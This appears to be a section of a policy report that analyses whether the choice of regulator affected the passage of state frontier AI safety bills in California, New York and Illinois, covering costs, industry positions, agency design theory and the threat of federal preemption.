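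## Does the choice of regulator change a bill's chance of becoming law?

The choice of regulator probably has only a small effect on whether a frontier AI bill becomes law. Negotiators in California and New York cared enough about the choice to change it late in the process, but no official has publicly said that a bill passed or failed because of it. The bills that became law also required less of developers and had more support from AI companies, and either difference could explain why they passed.

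### Cost estimates

California's Assembly Appropriations Committee generally puts a bill on its suspense file if the bill would cost the state $150,000 or more a year, and can then hold it without explaining why. A new division would easily cost more than that, but so would giving an existing agency enough work for two employees.

When the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations heard SB 53, for example, on August 20, 2025, the bill still had the attorney general receiving incident reports. The September 5 text gave that job to Cal OES. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), the attorney general's Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff and some outside consultants, and said it could not carry out the bill unless the legislature gave it more money.

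Moving the reports to Cal OES does not seem to have saved anything. The later estimates come from the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

| Body | Estimate in August 2025 | Estimate in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | Unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires enforcement staff |
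| Cal OES | No role | Possibly the low millions a year, plus significant one-time costs |
| Department of Technology | No role | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Government Operations Agency, to plan CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |

The September version needed money for three bodies to do roughly what the Department of Justice would have done alone. It may have cost more in total, even though legislators had removed some of the work, such as handling audit summaries. Saving money is therefore a weak explanation for choosing Cal OES.

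Even the highest estimate for SB 1047's division and board, $10 million a year, was less than 0.005 percent of California's General Fund. A fiscal committee is unlikely to stop a bill over that amount if the leadership supports the bill, but it can use the hearing to demand changes. One did so in 2024, when it released SB 1047 on the condition that the division be removed. This is the best direct evidence that a fiscal committee can affect the choice of regulator, though the same deal included other concessions to the bill's critics.

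### Objections from industry and agencies

The evidence that companies oppose new bureaucracies comes mainly from SB 1047, when Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the division the bill would have created. Later bills drew little of this criticism. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent legislators a long list of objections to SB 53. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue, and to allow 60 days to fix violations before penalties applied.

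Their only complaint about Cal OES concerned the internal-use summaries. They considered quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that the office would have to protect the summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", though any body that received them would face the same problem.

Schweikert reported that TechNet, in objecting to the audits in Illinois, complained of a lack of "clear regulatory guardrails", which is almost a request for more government. In New York, Tech:NYC welcomed the plan for DIGIT. SB 1047's critics may have objected more to the division's powers than to its being new. This is an inference, because few companies have explained their views on the choice of regulator.

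Agencies can also resist new duties. The Department of Justice's warning about SB 53 may not have been resistance, since departments often respond this way to an unfunded duty and there is no public evidence that it asked to lose the job. Illinois's emergency agency was among those that requested changes to SB 315 before the bill gained developer fees. An existing agency can bargain over its role in this way, but a dedicated office has no staff to bargain or speak up for it until the legislature creates it.

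### Governors and attorneys general

The enacted laws all direct reports to an agency under the governor, and no bill that relied on the attorney general alone has become law. SB 53 adds support for this pattern because the recipient changed within a single bill. The attorney general's incident reporting duties moved to Cal OES after talks with Governor Newsom's administration. Similarly, after Governor Hochul negotiated with the RAISE Act's sponsors, the attorney general no longer received reports directly.

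The public record shows that Newsom's staff took part in the talks, but not that they asked for Cal OES. Adam Billen of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told legislators that the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders, according to a CalMatters transcript. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups and academics were also involved. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

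A governor has reasons to prefer an agency they control. The governor's staff would hear about a dangerous incident early and could direct the response. A separately elected attorney general can act without the governor's approval and may want the governor's job. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, briefly ran against Governor Hochul for the 2022 Democratic nomination.

Rivalry is still a speculative explanation. The governors and attorneys general of all three states are Democrats, and each law left the attorney general in charge of the largest penalties. A governor who wanted to weaken a rival would be unlikely to accept that. Companies may have wanted to report to an office that could not sue them, or the drafters may have thought an emergency agency would respond faster. Governor Pritzker signed a bill that also sends reports to Illinois's attorney general, so at least one governor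 did not insist on sole control.

### Distrust of rulemaking

Direct evidence shows that opposition changed one bill's rulemaking provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of the attorney general's rulemaking power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. That power was fairly narrow, because any definition the attorney general updated could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI development.

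New York then enacted a law with much broader rulemaking powers. One possible reason for the difference is that California's attorney general could have brought new companies under the law. DIGIT can ask covered companies for more information, but it can't change which companies are covered. A company just outside the definition would have more to fear from California's version.

It is less clear that legislators themselves distrusted rulemaking. They may have removed the power only because companies objected or Newsom's staff wanted it gone.

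### Why four bills cannot settle the question

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the law | Government Operations Agency, a new board and the attorney general | Existing bodies | New office in DFS, with the attorney general | Existing bodies |
| Must developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes? | Yes | No, but they must follow their own frameworks | No, but they must follow their own frameworks | No, but they must follow their own frameworks from 2028 |
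| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Industry's position | OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it | Anthropic supported it; trade groups wanted changes | Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | Signed | Signed after nearly unanimous votes |

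SB 1047 was vetoed even after its proposed division was removed, while the RAISE Act became law after an office was added. The simplest explanation is that the duties in each bill mattered more than the choice of regulator. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed to gain traction, while more moderate ones became law.

A bill's duties also affect which regulator it needs. SB 1047's early drafts required developers to follow detailed safety guidance, so someone had to write that guidance. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, which leaves much less for a dedicated office to do. Ambitious duties and dedicated offices therefore tend to appear in the same bills, and it is hard to tell which one draws the opposition.

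Political conditions also changed between the bills. Wiener had no enacted state law to copy in 2024, while Illinois's legislators had two. They also voted soon after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. CSIS reports that this led even the Trump administration to briefly explore government review of the most capable models before release. Illinois legislators heard testimony that three leading developers had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

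SB 315's sponsors also included the Republican leaders of both chambers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). One of them, Senator John Curran, became a chief co-sponsor after legislators answered his complaint about auditor qualifications. Nothing in the reported debate suggests he minded which agency received the reports.

Comparing versions of the same bill is more informative, because fewer other things differ. Removing the division from SB 1047 did not win the bill more votes. The Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 when the attorney general was to receive the reports, and by 12 to 1 after Cal OES became the recipient instead. The result hardly changed, even though the other amendments should have made the bill easier to support. Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799, which were nearly identical but named different recipients, both stalled, but this is weak evidence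 because negotiators had moved on to SB 315.

These comparisons could still miss an effect on governors. If Newsom's staff had privately warned that he would veto a bill giving the reports to the attorney general, Wiener would have changed the bill and there would have been no veto to observe, even though the choice of regulator could have been decisive. We would have much better evidence if a governor cited the regulator as a reason for a veto, or if a state enacted a law that relied on the attorney general alone. Senator Finegold's original Massachusetts bill would have been the first such law.

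### Do developer fees remove the cost objection?

A legislator worried about the budget should prefer the developer fees in New York and Illinois to California's reliance on its General Fund, but there is little sign that either fee-funded bill would have failed without the fees.

Neither the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act amendments nor the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 includes a cost estimate. LegiScan's list of actions on SB 315 shows no fiscal note (a formal cost estimate). Both chambers sent the bill to their executive committees, so no committee that specializes in spending held a hearing on it.

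The Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53 gives a rough idea of what developers might pay for similar work. If administering a law cost $2 million a year, two companies paying equal shares would owe $1 million each, and five would owe $400,000 each. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue owe the fee, so they could easily afford even $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue.

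SB 315 had strong support before it included any fees. The Senate Executive Committee voted 13 to 0 on May 13 to recommend the version without them. The fees may have mattered more to the emergency agency, which needed money for its new work, than to legislators deciding how to vote.

Fees also leave some costs for taxpayers. Neither law requires developers to pay for the attorney general's lawsuits, which could be the most expensive part of enforcement. New York's law, unlike Illinois's, does not mention recovering past deficits through later fees. Neither state would have anyone to charge if every large developer kept its models below the computing threshold.

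A fee would also face a legal difficulty in California. Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, classifies most state charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It exempts charges for the reasonable costs of some regulatory work, including licensing, inspections and audits. SB 53 requires none of these three, so a court might have treated a fee as a tax.

SB 53 passed with 57 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 29 of 40 in the Senate. If it had needed two-thirds, or 54 and 27 votes, Wiener could have lost only three Assembly members and two senators. A fee would have helped fund the bill but might have made it harder to pass.

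Fees address the complaint that taxpayers should not pay for a new regulator, but not the objections of companies that oppose the regulator itself. They also give those companies a financial reason to want it small.

### What theories of agency design predict

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that an agency's opponents usually help design it. Supporters of a new regulator rarely have enough votes to ignore the other side, so they compromise. Opponents then push for features that make the agency less effective, such as divided authority or slow procedures.

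One of Moe's examples is the federal workplace safety law of 1970. Unions wanted the Labor Department to run the whole program. The compromise let the Labor Department write standards and inspect workplaces, but gave appeals to a separate commission and research to an institute in the health department.

California fits this theory fairly well. The final versions of SB 1047 and SB 53 both divided authority among several bodies, and neither sent incident reports to the body that reviews which models the law covers. But the theory is about what opponents wanted, and there is no evidence that SB 53's opponents asked for Cal OES. Companies worried about lawsuits also had little reason to want SB 1047's reports sent to the attorney general.

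New York's choice of regulator is harder to explain as the work of opponents. Negotiations that weakened most of the RAISE Act also replaced two existing recipients with one specialized office that could write rules and charge fees. Moe also argued that chief executives want agencies they can control and so tend to favor simpler lines of authority, and DIGIT fits that argument well. However, a theory that can explain both a weaker regulator and a stronger one is difficult to test with so few cases.

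Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can't watch an agency closely and that bad decisions are hard to correct afterward. Legislators can instead set procedures in advance that give them warning of what the agency is doing and protect the groups whose support helped pass the law.

SB 53 has several such procedures. Officials must weigh a developer's trade secrets before passing on an incident report, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions but not adopt them. These rules will protect companies even after Newsom and Wiener have left office. New York requires DIGIT to send its annual report to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and to senior members of two technology committees, so legislators from either party can learn about the office's work without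 relying on the governor.

Other parts of the laws fit less well. New York gave DIGIT broad rulemaking authority with few instructions on how to use it, so most of the control over its rulemaking comes from the state's general rules on notice and public comment. In Illinois, a joint legislative committee can block agency rules, so legislators may have given up a check they already had when they let the emergency agency accept a federal standard without adopting a rule.

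Secrecy is a bigger problem for this theory. McCubbins and his colleagues expected affected groups to notice when an agency strayed from the original bargain and to alert legislators. Developers can do this because they know what they filed and how officials responded. Public records exemptions make it much harder for safety groups, which may never learn that an agency ignored a worrying report. An agency that hears complaints only from developers could gradually become more lenient.

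Both theories suggest that the same negotiations decide the regulator and win the votes to pass the bill. This is another reason to doubt that the choice of regulator has a separate, measurable effect.

### The threat of a federal override

A state that creates a new office also risks Congress overriding the law the office administers. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025). The Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1, and an attempt to add a ten-year ban to the annual defense bill also failed.

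President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, CSIS reports. A draft of the order had described SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost grants could make the law expensive to keep.

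In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws, including those that regulate "AI development", as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. Six months later, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would do so. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests.

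Congress might override state law, which is a reason to use an existing agency. If it did so soon after a state set up a dedicated office, much of the effort of setting it up would be wasted, whereas Cal OES staff could go back to handling ordinary cyberattacks. DIGIT is less exposed to this risk than an office that handled only frontier AI, because Hochul wants it to work on other technology issues too.

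Money spent on an attorney general's AI team may be safer still. Congress sometimes lets state attorneys general enforce federal rules, as in the 1998 law on children's online privacy. If it did the same for AI, New York's ASSET Unit could keep working after the RAISE Act's requirements ended.

The threat did not stop either state that acted after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review, with the new office already part of the agreement. Illinois legislators cited the lack of federal progress as a reason to act. But the threat may have influenced the details. All three laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, which would make it easier for a state to hand over some of the work.

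Copying California's text also weakened the argument that states were creating a confusing patchwork of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the three laws had effectively set a national compliance standard. Using different regulators does little to undermine that standard, since a developer can send much the same incident report to each state. Legislators can therefore choose a regulator that suits their state without giving Congress a much better case for overriding state laws.

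Wiener told The New Republic that Congress might not be able to ban state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Murphy v. NCAA* lends this some support by requiring Congress to regulate private parties instead of ordering states not to legislate. But Congress could probably do that by giving AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. States that invest in a new office are therefore relying mainly on Congress continuing to disagree about preempting state AI laws.
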